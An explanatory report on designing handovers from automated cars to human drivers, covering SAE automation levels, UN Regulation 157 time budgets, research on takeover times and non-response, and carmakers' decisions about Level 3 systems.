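# Designing the handover from automation to people who may not respond

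## What happens when an automated system hands control back

A handover is the transfer of control from an automated system to a person. Handovers occur in cars, aircraft, trains and process plants because engineers build most automated systems for a limited range of conditions and leave the rest to a human operator. That operator may have had nothing to do for the past hour, and may be asleep, out of the seat or busy with something else. Designers therefore have to plan for both the transfer and the possibility that nobody takes control.

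Most of the evidence comes from road vehicles, so the example here is a car. It is driving itself along a motorway at 110 km/h while the person in the driver's seat reads. Roadworks ahead have closed a lane, and the system cannot drive through them. They are outside its operational design domain, the engineering term for the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which a system can work.

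Much of the vocabulary comes from two documents. *J3016* (2021), a standard from the engineering standards body SAE International, defines the SAE levels of driving automation. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets the approval rules for automated lane keeping systems, which steer, accelerate and brake on motorway-type roads for long periods without driver input. The original rules allowed speeds up to 60 km/h. The version that took effect in January 2023 allows up to 130 km/h, so it covers the example car.

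### The handover sequence

The handover begins when the system detects that it is approaching its limit. Map or traffic data may show roadworks in advance, or the sensors may detect them only when the first cones come into range. United Nations rules require the system to warn the driver of an event known in advance early enough for the car to stop by itself before reaching it. For an unplanned event, such as road construction, bad weather, missing lane markings or a load falling from a truck, the system must warn the driver as soon as it detects the event, however close it is.

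The warning is the takeover request, an automated system's signal for a person to resume control. The regulation's term for it is "transition demand" and SAE's is "request to intervene". In the example car, it is a light with a sound or a vibration. If the person is reading on the car's built-in screen, the regulation also requires the system to shut that content off at the same moment, but the system can't do this for a printed book. The car keeps driving in the meantime because nobody else is in control yet, and it may slow down.

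The driver then notices the signal, puts the book down and looks up. They have to work out which lane has closed, how fast the traffic alongside is moving and whether there is a gap. They take hold of the wheel, find the pedals, and steer or brake. They still have to stabilise the car, which here means merging into the open lane, matching the speed of the other vehicles and holding the new lane. These steps overlap, so drivers can have their hands on the wheel before they understand why they need to take over.

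Because of that overlap, researchers have disagreed about what to time. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles and found inconsistent use of terms such as takeover time, reaction time and response time. An international standard, ISO 21959, counts from the request to "the start of manual driving". Some researchers take that to mean hands back on the wheel or a button press, while others wait for the first meaningful steering or braking. Liang and colleagues chose the later point, so takeover time here means the time from the takeover request to the person's first deliberate control input. Experimenters usually detect that input when the steering wheel has turned more than 2 degrees or the brake pedal has moved more than 10% of its travel.

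The choice of measure affects what a designer can learn from the result. Studies that Liang and colleagues cite found that the time drivers take to get their hands and feet into position changes little from one scenario to another, perhaps because the movement is close to a reflex. A designer can therefore learn little from that time about how long a driver needs to make sense of a lane closure. Even the stricter measure stops at the driver's first input, so it does not record whether the merge went well.

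The time budget is how long the person has: the time from the takeover request until the system stops driving normally or reaches the hazard. A sufficient budget has to exceed the takeover time, which varies widely between people and situations. Seconds are hard to picture at motorway speed, so it helps to convert them into distance:

110 km/h ÷ 3.6 ≈ 30.6 metres per second

30.6 m/s × 10 s ≈ 306 metres

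A car that holds a speed of about 110 km/h travels about 306 metres in the 10 seconds allowed for a handover. At the old limit of 60 km/h, it would travel 167 metres in that time.

If the driver does not respond, the regulation requires the system to begin a stopping manoeuvre, but no earlier than 10 seconds after the request, except after a severe failure. At 110 km/h, the car travels about 306 metres in those 10 seconds. It then needs roughly another 117 metres to stop if it brakes at 4 m/s², the regulation's normal ceiling for this manoeuvre, which brings the total to about 420 metres. A system that knows about the roadworks in advance and intends to hold 110 km/h until the last moment must therefore issue the request at least that far ahead of them.

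Even with the 10-second rule, a driver may have less than ten seconds before the car reaches a hazard. Suppose the sensors first recognise a closed lane at 200 metres. At 110 km/h, the car would reach it in about 6.5 seconds unless it slowed down. The regulation addresses this by separately requiring the system to be able to stop behind a blocked lane, whether or not a takeover request is running.

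### Who has to act at each level

SAE defines six levels of driving automation, from 0 to 5, and three of them are enough to describe the handover problem. These three differ in who watches the road and who responds when the system can no longer handle the driving.

| SAE level | Who watches the road | Who deals with a system limit | Position of the person who is reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 2, partial automation | The driver | The driver, with or without a warning | Failing at the task, which is to supervise |
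| Level 3, conditional automation | The system | A fallback user, after a request | Need not watch the road, but must take over when asked |
| Level 4, high automation | The system | The system | A passenger, who can go on reading |

At Level 2 the system steers and controls speed, but the driver must notice hazards and correct the system's mistakes. The United Nations regulates these systems separately, as driver assistance, and leaves responsibility with the driver. There is no handover in the full sense, because the driver never gave up the task.

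Level 3 introduces the fallback user, who need not watch the road while the system drives but must take over when asked, like the person reading in the example car. SAE calls the required state receptivity and distinguishes it from monitoring by noting that someone can become aware of a ringing telephone or a fire alarm without having watched for it. The system must keep driving for at least several seconds after the request. Lower-level aids are not required to do this. In one of SAE's examples, a Level 1 steering aid loses a camera, displays a fault message and switches itself off at the same moment.

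When a trip cannot or should not continue, a Level 4 system must be able to bring the car to a stable state by itself. This state is called the minimal risk condition, and the action the vehicle takes to reach it, usually a controlled stop, is the minimal risk manoeuvre. SAE's definition requires the car to have stopped but does not specify where, and some places are much more dangerous than others. A contributor to the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) had earlier proposed ranking them, from an active traffic lane, through narrow and wide shoulders, to a car park or the front of a hospital emergency department. Newer UN drafting uses the term "mitigated risk condition" and is similarly flexible. In the working-group text listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the car is fully stopped with the parking brake on, but how it reaches that state depends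 on the situation.

Level 4 guarantees that the car can reach safety by itself after a failure. Level 3 does not, though a Level 3 car may sometimes be able to pull onto the shoulder without the driver. In a 2021 interview with the trade magazine Autonomous Vehicle Engineering, the chair of SAE's committee explained that a car is still Level 3 if it can reach safety by itself everywhere except on a bridge with no shoulder.

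The level numbers describe the role that the designer gave the person, not what the person is actually doing. In SAE's scheme, someone who uses adaptive cruise control and stops watching the road is still the driver, and a fallback user who has fallen asleep still counts as the fallback. Level 3 also does not specify what happens when nobody responds to a request to take over. SAE allows for a separate vehicle function that stops the car in its path after a prolonged failure to respond, but does not make it part of the level. Cars approved under the UN regulation fit the Level 3 description, but the regulation requires them to stop if nobody takes over.

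### Four ways the handover can fail

In the roadworks case, the system may never issue a request, because it can ask for help only with limits that it recognises. If its software mistakes the cones for ordinary lane edges, or follows old lane markings toward the closed section, nothing triggers a request and the person goes on reading. United Nations rules require the system to recognise every situation in which it needs to return control, and the manufacturer to declare the types of situation that will trigger a request. But the system can still fail to detect a situation that it is required to recognise, and the manufacturer's list covers only the situations its engineers thought of.

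The fallback user is a poor safeguard against this failure. SAE International expects that person to notice an obvious vehicle fault without being told, such as a burst tyre that drags the car to one side. It does not expect them to notice the glass falling out of a door mirror, which doesn't affect the automated driving. A misread lane closure produces no jolt, so the user can catch it only by watching the road, which Level 3 does not require them to do. A louder alarm or a longer time budget would not help, because both take effect only after the system issues a request.

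The system may also request a takeover and get no response. The person may be asleep, ill, wearing headphones or in the back seat. Driver-monitoring sensors can detect some of these states beforehand, but if the driver is unconscious, the system still has no one to hand control to.

The response may also come late. If the budget is 10 seconds and the first deliberate input comes after 12, the car travels a further 61 metres at full speed in those 2 seconds. If the system switches off at the end of its budget, nobody is steering over that distance. A system that has begun to stop the car may be braking, or moving toward the shoulder, when a startled person seizes the wheel. Average takeover times hide this problem because a minority of drivers take far longer than the mean.

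Finally, the person may respond in time but do the wrong thing. They may brake hard with a lorry close behind, or swerve into a lane they have not checked. By the usual measure this is a successful takeover, and possibly a quick one. Liang and colleagues report that tight time budgets tend to produce both short takeover times and poor driving afterwards, so a fast response can be a sign of a bad handover. People who have not been driving for a while also lose some awareness of the traffic around them, which makes such errors more likely.

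The term non-response covers a driver who does nothing, responds too late or responds wrongly, because each leaves the car without adequate human control within the time budget. It does not cover cases where the system issues no takeover request, since the driver then has nothing to respond to. Preventing those cases depends on the system's ability to detect its own limits.

### What a designer can assume about the person

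A designer can assume that the person will notice the request and act adequately in time. This produces a response-dependent design, which is safe only if the assumption holds. The example car has such a design if it stops steering after ten seconds whether or not anyone has hold of the wheel, and its safety is then limited by how reliably the person in the seat responds.

Alternatively, the designer can make the system response-independent, meaning that the car must reach a safe state even if the person does nothing. This requires sensors, brakes, steering and power that still work in the conditions that made the handover necessary, and an acceptable place to stop.

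Neither assumption determines whether the system should ask for help. A Level 4 car that is about to leave its operational design domain may prompt the person in the driver's seat to drive on, and if nobody suitable is there, it brings itself to a minimal risk condition. SAE International does not call this prompt a "request to intervene", because safe operation does not require an answer. Asking is still worthwhile because a person who takes over at roadworks can merge and continue the journey, whereas a car left to itself may stop on a motorway. In its 2020 call for evidence, *Safe Use of Automated Lane Keeping System (ALKS)*, the UK Department for Transport asked how to encourage drivers to respond so that cars would not stop in a live lane.

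A stop that needs no human response protects against drivers who don't respond and many who respond late. It doesn't help when the system fails to recognise a lane closure, because the same detection triggers both the request and the stop. It also may not help when the driver responds wrongly, since a hand on the wheel can end the automated control that would have kept the car safe. United Nations rules partly address this. During a request, taking hold of the wheel switches the system off only if the system also confirms that the driver is attentive, for example by looking at the road. The system may also suppress a driver's input that would cause an imminent collision. But a driver who is looking at the road can pass the attention check and still misjudge a gap in traffic.

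## Choosing whether safety may depend on a human response

A car's designers have to decide early whether safety may depend on a person acting in time, because this decision determines how many backup systems the car needs. The three main arrangements correspond to SAE Levels 2, 3 and 4. The Level 3 car in the table stops itself if nobody takes over, as United Nations rules require.

| | Supervising driver (Level 2) | Fallback user and automatic stop (Level 3) | No human fallback (Level 4) |
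|---|---|---|---|
| What the person must do | Watch the road throughout and correct mistakes, even without a warning | Stay awake and in the driver's seat, and take over on request | Nothing |
| What the car must do alone | Steer and control its speed | Drive, recognise its limits, keep driving after a request, and stop if nobody responds | Drive, recognise its limits and always reach a minimal risk condition |
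| Equipment | Sensors and a computer, often with driver monitoring | More sensors and computing power, driver monitoring, and backup steering, braking and power | The same backups, with sensing and computing good enough to reach a safe stop anywhere in the operational design domain |
| If the person misses a request | The car may crash, and the driver usually bears responsibility | The car stops, possibly in a traffic lane, and the law may hold the manufacturer or the user responsible | The car reaches safety by itself, and responsibility falls mainly on the company |

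The biggest difference in equipment comes from what the car must do after a fault. If a Level 2 car's steering motor fails, the driver should already be watching and can turn the wheel. A Level 3 user may be reading, so the car must keep steering until that person takes over or, if they don't, until it has stopped. Engineers call a system fail-operational if it keeps working after a fault. Building such a system usually means fitting two of each part that might fail.

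Mercedes-Benz's plans show roughly how much equipment a supervising driver replaces. Its current supervised system, MB.Drive Assist Pro, already uses a central computer and a lidar, which measures distance with laser light. According to WardsAuto, upgrading the system to Level 3 will mainly require fully redundant steering, braking and power.

The backups have to last for some time. In ΤΑ ΝΕΑ's *«Κενό γράμμα» η υπόσχεση για αυτοκίνητα χωρίς οδηγό έως το 2028* (2026), a Greek newspaper report, Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina, says that a Level 3 car must drive itself for the length of a football field after reaching its limit. He puts that at six seconds or more, and probably much more. In six seconds, a car travels 100 metres at 60 km/h and about 183 metres at 110 km/h.

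A Level 4 car needs similar backups and must also be able to end every trip safely. Companies make this easier by restricting where the car operates. Waymo, the robotaxi company that began as Google's self-driving car project, ran its early minivans only on well-mapped roads where it had tested extensively. Passengers had two driving controls, a button to start the ride and another to ask the car to pull over, as Dave reported in *Google ditched autopilot driving feature after test user napped behind wheel* (2017).

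Some Level 2 cars can stop themselves too. Fortune (2016) reported on a US government letter about Super Cruise, a hands-free system General Motors was then developing, which described a car that would stop automatically if the driver was not attentive. But Level 2 does not guarantee such a stop, and a car designed to stop when the driver is inattentive may be unable to do so if its steering or brakes have also failed.

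Responsibility for a missed request is clearest at the two ends of the table. At Level 3, the manufacturer is liable while the system is active, according to S&P Global, but the user may still be blamed for failing to react in time. Exame reported in *GM anuncia piloto automático que permitirá tirar os olhos da estrada* (2025) that the safety researcher Alexandra Mueller has raised concerns about this. A later section covers the law, which differs between countries.

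### The case for relying on people

People can deal with events the designers never thought of. Google's road tests provide some evidence for this. Between September 2014 and November 2015, its test drivers took control for safety reasons 69 times. Google estimated in its report to the California authorities that the cars would otherwise have caused 10 accidents, according to 9to5Google.

The test drivers also responded quickly, taking control an average of 0.84 seconds after the system signalled that it was about to switch off, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Google's self-driving cars still need humans, says company report*. This is not quite a takeover time, because a driver can take control before making the first deliberate steering or braking input. More importantly, the test drivers' job was to watch the road. Their record supports relying on a driver who is really supervising,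 but it is little evidence of how someone who is reading would respond.

A person can also act as an independent layer of protection. The driver's eyes do not share a power supply or software with the car's cameras, so one fault is unlikely to disable both. This is a good argument for a second layer, but the driver is not fully independent of the car. A fallback user waits for the system's request, so a detection failure can make both layers fail. A supervising driver doesn't need a request, but may check the road less often after months of uneventful driving. This is called complacency, and it weakens the human layer as the automation improves.

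The third argument concerns money and coverage. TimesLIVE's *Carmakers advance ‘eyes-off’ driving as safety and liability concerns grow* (2026) reported that carmakers told the consultancy McKinsey a Level 3 motorway system costs up to $1.5 billion to develop, roughly twice as much as a Level 2 system that can also work on city streets. Retail prices show a similar gap. According to *Autonomous Driving*, from the German technology site heise, BMW charged €6,000 for a Level 3 option that worked at up to 60 km/h, and charges €1,450 for a supervised package that works at up to 130 km/h.

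The supervised system is cheaper partly because the driver does some of the work by watching the road, so they gain comfort but no free time. In Associated Press' *From ‘Hands-Free’ to ‘Eyes-Off’* (2026), Sam Abuelsamid, an analyst at the research firm Telemetry, expects customers to pay more once they can look away, because only then do they get time back. A comparison of development costs also leaves out the cost of any crashes when supervision fails.

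### The case against, and Google's change of plan

The main objection is that people stop paying attention when a machine drives well. Google came to this view after planning to sell a freeway system that relied on drivers. In autumn 2012 it lent automated Lexus cars to employees from outside the project for their commutes. The volunteers drove onto the freeway themselves, settled into one lane and then switched the system on. Google told them to pay attention 100% of the time. They signed forms promising to do so, and they knew they were on camera.

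Waymo's *Why we're aiming for fully self-driving vehicles* (2015) reports that volunteers liked the company's cars, but that one of them, travelling at 65 mph (105 km/h), turned around to look for a laptop on the back seat so he could charge his phone. It concludes that people trust technology very quickly once they see it work. The company considered features that would keep drivers engaged, then decided to build cars that needed no driver.

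In 2017 Waymo showed journalists videos of test users napping, putting on make-up and handling their phones in cars travelling at up to 56 mph (90 km/h). Its chief executive, John Krafcik, said the company had chosen full automation a couple of days after the napping incident, though he joined only in 2015, after the decision was made. Dave reported that the company filmed these tests in 2013, while the earlier account begins in 2012, so the trials may have run across both years.

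Google made its decision mainly for safety, though the 2015 account also mentions the appeal of serving people who cannot drive. Google saw volunteers fail to supervise and inferred that an alarm would not get them to retake control safely. The evidence behind the decision is suggestive but thin. Neither account gives the number of volunteers or measures how often they looked away. The volunteers also had the duties of a Level 2 driver, and neither account describes how they responded to a real takeover request.

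One reply is that a car can now check whether the driver is watching. GM's Super Cruise tracks the driver's gaze and switches off when the driver looks away for too long, according to Semafor's *GM takes self-driving competition to a new level*. This partly answers the objection at Level 2. At Level 3 the user is allowed to look away, so monitoring can only establish that the person is awake, in the seat and probably able to respond.

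Another objection is that people take too long to regain control. Waymo cited a Virginia Tech study in which drivers needed five to eight seconds to do so safely, and a US government study in which some took up to 17 seconds to respond to alerts and take control. At 110 km/h, a car travels about 520 metres in 17 seconds. Designers can address this by making the request earlier and having the car stop if nobody responds. A stop that begins 10 seconds after the request would already be under way when the slowest of those drivers responded. An earlier request is possible for mapped roadworks, but not for a load that has just fallen from a lorry.

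Krafcik said drivers found it hard to take over because they had "lost contextual awareness", meaning they no longer knew what the traffic around them was doing. Designers can reduce this problem by choosing where planned handovers happen, for example on a straight stretch well before an exit. They can't choose the location when a sensor fails in heavy traffic.

Walker Smith suggests in ΤΑ ΝΕΑ that it may make more sense to skip Level 3 and go straight to Level 4. A car that has to keep driving safely after reaching its limit already needs much of the equipment to drive without a human. The counterargument is that driving for six more seconds is much easier than finding a safe place to stop on every road where the system operates. A human driver also lets the manufacturer sell a car that can handle the motorway but not the exit ramp.

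### Why some carmakers left Level 3 while others planned to enter

Stellantis, Mercedes-Benz and BMW gave mostly financial reasons for stepping back from Level 3 in 2025 and 2026. The argument about inattentive drivers was more than a decade old by then.

Stellantis, which owns Jeep and Chrysler, announced in February 2025 that its Level 3 system was ready for use, but never launched it. Three people familiar with the programme blamed high costs, technological challenges and doubts about consumer demand, according to Reuters' *Stellantis shelves Level 3 driver-assistance program as it downscales software ambitions* (2025). They did not expect Stellantis to deploy the system. The company acknowledged only limited demand and said the technology was still "available and ready to be deployed". In 2026 S&P Global still listed the programme as shelved and added the complexity of validation to the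 reasons.

Mercedes-Benz sold a Level 3 system, Drive Pilot. In the United States it worked at up to 40 mph (64 km/h), in clear daylight, on certain highways in California and Nevada. Customers paid for the hardware plus $2,500 a year for the service, according to TechSpot's *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now*. In Germany the limit rose to 95 km/h at the end of 2024. Mercedes still left the option out of the revised S-Class, its flagship saloon. It told WardsAuto that it had reassessed the system's value to customers and the regulations in the United States, where it would have had to certify the system state by state.

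The company describes this as a pause. It is working on a Level 3 system for speeds up to 81 mph (130 km/h), which a spokesperson expected in "a few years", and is testing a Level 4 robotaxi in Abu Dhabi. Meanwhile, it is expanding supervised driving. DeMattia reports in *Mercedes Is Bringing Hands-Free Driving To Certain U.S. Highways In 2027* that a hands-free motorway system comparable to Super Cruise will reach selected customers in California in December 2026 and the rest of the country in spring 2027.

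BMW introduced its Level 3 option, Personal Pilot L3, in the 7 Series in March 2024 and dropped it from the 2026 facelift, citing limited customer benefit and a lack of demand. In March 2026 its head of research and development, Joachim Post, said that demand was still too weak to make Level 3 profitable, but that BMW would return to it if a viable business model emerged. *Autonome Auto-Zukunft*, an article in the German trade magazine Autohaus, also describes BMW and Mercedes as leaving Level 3 for now.

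None of the three companies said in these statements that drivers were failing to take over, so the retreat is weak evidence that the handover itself is unsafe. Outsiders have been more willing to make that argument. The analyst firm TechInsights, for instance, wrote in *BMW's L3 Retreat* (2026) that BMW's handover problem had been "managed rather than solved". Krafcik, who had by then left Waymo and sat on the board of the electric carmaker Rivian, said of Level 3 that "the juice isn't worth the squeeze", but he was talking about what carmakers and customers got for their effort.

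Safety and cost are hard to separate completely, though. Backup steering is a safety measure that adds cost. Liability gives a manufacturer a reason to limit the system to low speeds and good weather, which makes it less useful to customers. A company can therefore truthfully blame weak demand when safety requirements have made its product expensive and restricted.

Ford announced in January 2026 that it would sell a Level 3 system from 2028, for use on certain highways. Drivers will have to retake control when the car prompts them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *At CES, Automakers Push Software-Defined Vehicles and Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). The system will use lidar and cost extra on a new family of electric vehicles, the first of which has a target price of $30,000. TimesLIVE's *Ford to offer its first hands-off driver-assistance system in 2028* (2026) reported that Ford had not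 yet decided the price of the option or whether to sell it by subscription. Ford also makes a commercial argument. Its head of electric vehicles, Doug Field, said the company could start saving drivers time immediately and affordably.

Honda had similar plans for its 0 Series of electric cars. As of February 2026, it was aiming for mass production after 2027, ΤΑ ΝΕΑ reported.

In October 2025, GM announced an "eyes-off" motorway system for the 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ, an electric SUV, and news reports described it as Level 3. A year later, GM kept the date and said it would extend the system to pickups and other models. But its chief product officer, Sterling Anderson, said, "We are not developing L3 autonomy." *Autonomous Hands-Off Driving Coming to GM 1st to 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ* (Walford, 2026) reports that Anderson sees a gap between systems that need a ready human and systems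 that do not, and that GM intends to move directly from the first kind to the second.

Anderson's reasons include safety. Jacobs reports in *General Motors to launch eyes-off self-driving Cadillac Escalade IQ* that Anderson argues that expecting drivers to be ready at a moment's notice has proved ineffective. Google abandoned driver handover for a similar reason, but GM still plans to put its system in a car with a driver's seat.

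### How Level 3 combines both assumptions

The design GM described in 2025 still includes a handover. The car alerts the driver with sounds, lights and vibration when it approaches an exit ramp or meets a situation that needs manual control. If the driver does not respond, the car looks for a safe place to stop. GM's test vehicles have redundant steering, braking and 12-volt power, which the car would need to make such a stop after a fault.

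That description could fit either Level 3 or Level 4. Anderson says the system will operate safely without continuous supervision, but that is also true of any Level 3 system within its limits. The level depends on whether the car can always reach a minimal risk condition by itself. If it can, the alert at the exit ramp is a convenience for the driver; otherwise, safety in some places still depends partly on the driver's response.

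Under the United Nations rules, a Level 3 car prompts the driver to take over but must be able to stop by itself if the driver doesn't respond. Stopping automatically is also risky, because a lorry could run into the back of a car standing in a motorway lane. The more often drivers respond, the less often the car has to stop this way.

A manufacturer therefore pays for backup steering, brakes and power, and for a system that checks whether the user is fit to take over. The user gets time to read, but can't sleep or move to the back seat. This probably helps explain why the first Level 3 systems were hard to sell, especially when they only worked up to 60 km/h.

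To find where such a car still depends on its user, designers can go through each way it could reach a limit and assume that nobody responds. On a motorway with a wide shoulder, the car might stop on the shoulder. On a bridge with no shoulder, it might have to stop in a lane. The designers could add equipment that lets the car drive to the far side of the bridge, or keep the system switched off on that road. If they do neither, the risk on the bridge depends partly on how often people take over in time, so the designers need evidence of that rate.

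## Estimating how quickly people take over, and how often they do not

If safety depends on a person taking over, the designer needs to know how long people take and how often they fail to do it in time. Researchers have measured takeover times in well over a hundred experiments, but they know much less about how often people fail. The volunteers were usually awake and expecting a request, and average takeover times leave out anyone who never responds.

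### What 129 studies found

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. Many studies tested drivers under several conditions, such as with and without a phone, so the dataset contains 520 average take-over times, one for each condition. These averages range from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds.

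Their measure is slightly broader than the time from a takeover request to the first deliberate control input. In 34 of the 520 conditions the system gave no request, so timing started when a hazard appeared. Timing could also end at a button press. Level 2 systems, whose drivers should have been watching the road, account for 62 of the conditions, including nearly all of the 34 without a request. The average time was 2.14 seconds at Level 2 and 2.80 seconds at Level 3 and above.

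To find out what makes drivers slower, Zhang and colleagues compared conditions within the same experiment, where most other circumstances stayed the same.

| Comparison | Average change in takeover time | Studies behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Long time budget instead of a short one | +1.35 s | Six or more |
| Handheld device instead of none | +1.33 s | Six or more |
| Eyes closed instead of alert with no other task | +1.19 s | Five or fewer |
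| Other traffic instead of an empty road | +0.49 s | Five or fewer |
| Visual task without a handheld device, instead of no task | +0.29 s | Six or more |
| A takeover request instead of no request | −0.58 s | Six or more |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s | Six or more |
| Sound instead of a visual signal alone | −1.41 s | Five or fewer |

The handheld device probably matters so much because the driver has to put it down. In a separate experiment, Zhang and others found that moving the arms from another task to the controls took longer than noticing and processing the request.

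Practice makes many published takeover times shorter than a motorist's would be. In 92 of the 129 studies, the same people drove in more than one condition, so they had already practised before some of their responses. A motorist who has not seen a takeover request for weeks is more like a volunteer responding to their first one.

Zhang and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to all 520 averages, which lets a designer combine several effects. The model uses the logarithm of the time, so each factor multiplies the prediction. Suppose a Level 3 driver is watching a fixed screen and hears a request 8 to 15 seconds before the system reaches its limit. The predicted average is 2.75 seconds. Holding a device multiplies it by about 1.26, and having to allow for other traffic multiplies it by about 1.20:

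2.75 s × 1.26 × 1.20 ≈ 4.2 s

The average of 4.2 seconds is well under 10 seconds, but a designer needs to know how many drivers take longer than 10.

### Why averages mislead

The range from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds is a range of group averages, so some individual drivers took longer than 19.79 seconds. The longest average evidently comes from an experiment by Politis and colleagues, who gave drivers a 60-second countdown. The standard deviation in that experiment, which measures how widely individual times spread around the average, was 9.3 seconds.

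Takeover times also have a lopsided distribution. They can't be less than zero, but a few drivers take very long to respond, which pulls the mean above the median, the time by which half the drivers have responded. From the fourteen studies that reported both, Zhang and colleagues estimated that the mean was about 12% higher than the median.

Two groups of drivers can have the same mean takeover time but present very different risks. In a hypothetical group of 100 drivers, everyone takes between 2 and 4 seconds, and the mean is 3. In a second hypothetical group of 100, 98 drivers take 2.7 seconds and two take 18. The mean is still about 3 seconds, but two drivers would miss a 10-second deadline.

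The mean takeover time gives some indication of how slow the slowest drivers are. Across 397 conditions, the mean and the standard deviation had a correlation of 0.82, so conditions that slow the average driver also tend to make takeover times more varied. A design change that adds one second to the mean may therefore add considerably more to the slowest times.

This still doesn't give a designer the share of drivers who miss a deadline. Zhang and colleagues note that collision risk depends on the outliers, and they warn against using their results to set a generally safe time budget. They ask researchers to publish the time of every takeover, because the means and standard deviations in most papers cannot show the shape of the tail.

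### Why drivers take longer when they have longer

Zhang and colleagues describe an earlier review by Eriksson and Stanton, which covered 25 studies and listed the average takeover times for the most common time budgets. Drivers took longer when they had more time, averaging 1.14 seconds with 3 seconds available, 2.05 with 4, 2.69 with 6 and 3.04 with 7. Soares, Lobo and colleagues (2021), in *Takeover performance evaluation using driving simulation*, found the same tendency in 36 simulator studies.

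This is probably because these times reflect motivation as well as ability. A driver about to hit a stationary car brakes as fast as possible, while one with more time can check the mirrors and adjust the seat first, which makes the takeover slower but probably better. Zhang and colleagues conclude that designers should not necessarily aim for a low average takeover time.

Designers therefore can't take a response time from one experiment and apply it where drivers have more or less time available. If drivers average 2.7 seconds when they have 6, they may be hurrying and take over with little idea of the traffic. A driver who takes 12 seconds when 30 are available might have managed it in 8.

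The increase in takeover time seems to level off as the budget grows. Wu and others, in an experiment tabulated by Liang and colleagues, tested budgets of 3, 7, 11 and 15 seconds and found average takeover times of 2.07, 2.98, 3.47 and 3.08 seconds. Wan and Wu tried budgets of up to 60 seconds and still found averages of about 2 to 3 seconds. Politis's drivers took far longer with a 60-second budget, perhaps because the countdown showed them they had a minute.

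The time left after the driver's first input matters too, because the driver still has to complete the manoeuvre. Liang and colleagues call this margin the takeover buffer when a designer sets it in advance:

time budget = predicted takeover time + takeover buffer

One group subtracted the observed takeover times from the time budgets that researchers had recommended. The difference, or buffer, averaged 6.00 seconds, while takeover times averaged 2.65 seconds. Another group tested margins of 3, 4, 5 and 6 seconds and found that 4 seconds was the shortest that kept collisions at or below its chosen rate.

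The recommended budgets of 5 to 15 seconds are weaker evidence than they look. In eight of the eleven experiments in the table, researchers recommended the longest budget they had tried, or a longer one. Someone who tests only 4 and 7 seconds can learn that 7 works better, but not whether 12 would improve on it.

Very long time budgets may also cause problems. Huang and Pitts, whom Liang and colleagues cite, suggest that drivers may dismiss an early request as a false alarm because they can't yet see anything wrong. Liang and colleagues therefore propose adaptive budgets, in which the car predicts how long the driver will need in the current traffic and adds a buffer. This could help drivers who are slow in predictable ways, such as those holding a phone. But the car must detect the automation's limit early enough, and its prediction must be right for the slowest drivers, on whom there is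 the least data.

### How the evidence bears on the 10-second allowance

United Nations rules normally give the driver at least 10 seconds before the car begins its stopping manoeuvre. Walch and colleagues reviewed 17 takeover studies and concluded that 10 seconds seemed adequate, though the driver's state and the situation affect the result. Melcher and colleagues gave drivers 10 seconds to take over at 100 km/h, and the drivers took between 1.4 and 6.7 seconds. On this evidence, most alert drivers can make their first input within 10 seconds.

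The UK Department for Transport's *Regaining Situational Awareness as a User in Charge* (2025) reports a less reassuring result. Researchers at University College London and Loughborough University tested 97 people in eight simulator trials each. In one scenario, the car was travelling at 68 mph (109 km/h) in light traffic when a roadworks sign prompted a takeover request. In the other, it was travelling at 37 mph (60 km/h) in congestion, and the request came when the traffic cleared. Before each request, participants watched a film on a mounted phone, played Tetris on a handheld one, read a magazine, did a puzzle, drank, pretended to eat popcorn or did nothing.

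Participants had 30 seconds to take control, and some took more than 10 seconds, either because they were carefully putting things away or because they were slow. Even putting the lid back on a pen could interfere with a safe and timely takeover. Responses were slower and more variable at the roadworks than in congestion, though the difference was less than half a second, or about 15 metres of travel at motorway speed.

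These results don't prove that anyone needed more than 10 seconds. Nobody told the participants about a 10-second limit, and they were instructed to take control "as soon as you feel ready and safe to do so". With a shorter deadline, some would probably have hurried. The two universities also measured different things. At University College London, timing stopped when the driver used the wheel or pedals. At Loughborough, the participant said "Ready to drive" and a researcher then handed over control, so those times are not strictly takeover times.

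In other respects the test was easier than a real journey. The automated drive lasted only two to four minutes before each request, and participants had already practised. Some still took more than 10 seconds to take over, so a designer should not assume that everyone will do so within that time after an hour of reading.

An experiment on Dutch roads shows how differently skilled drivers can behave from one another. Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues (2026), in *How should drivers’ use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?*, studied eight professional driving assessors, who train driving examiners. In this Wizard-of-Oz study, each assessor sat in the back of a car behind a dummy steering wheel and a screen that showed the road ahead, while a hidden professional driver controlled the car. The simulated system worked in traffic jams at up to 60 km/h, and the assessors took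 control by pressing two buttons.

The assessors received 54 non-urgent requests and 34 urgent ones. They also took control 43 times without a request, often to keep up with surrounding traffic or let others merge. Most kept watching the road even though the system allowed them to look away. One attributed this to professional habit, and another said ordinary drivers would probably check their mirrors less often.

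Four of the urgent requests were escalations of non-urgent ones. Before tunnels, for example, the experimenter escalated when the assessor had not taken control. So even these experts may not always have acted on the first signal. But the experimenters chose when to escalate, and the study focused on what the assessors said, so it isn't evidence for or against the 10-second figure.

### How well people drive after taking over

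Drivers can put their hands on the wheel, or even start braking, without understanding the traffic. In the UK study, people using phones often took control quickly because they hadn't stopped what they were doing, and some continued while starting to drive. A timer would record those as fast takeovers. Few participants checked their mirrors after a request, and most looked at the road ahead and the speedometer. A driver merging at roadworks also needs to know what is behind and alongside.

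The Dutch assessors were more likely to check their mirrors, but they too could act before they understood the situation. One said that going straight for the buttons when the screen turned red "actually happened by itself". Several could not tell why the system had asked them to take over. One wondered whether he had missed a hazard or the system had reacted to a motorcyclist.

In *A Longitudinal Simulator Study to Explore Drivers' Behaviour*, Large, Burnett and colleagues had 49 drivers make a commute-style journey on five consecutive days, with Level 3 automation on part of the route. RAC Foundation's *Taking back control* (2019), which appears to describe the same study, reports that many participants swerved within their lane when they took over, even after advance warning. About half had to look down to check that their feet were on the correct pedals, and still did so at the end of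 the week. Practice can make responses quicker without eliminating these problems.

Participants kept the car straightest in an emergency handover on the fourth day, when severe weather interrupted the automation. The urgency may have made them more alert. But a driver can keep a car straight without noticing that the lane is about to close.

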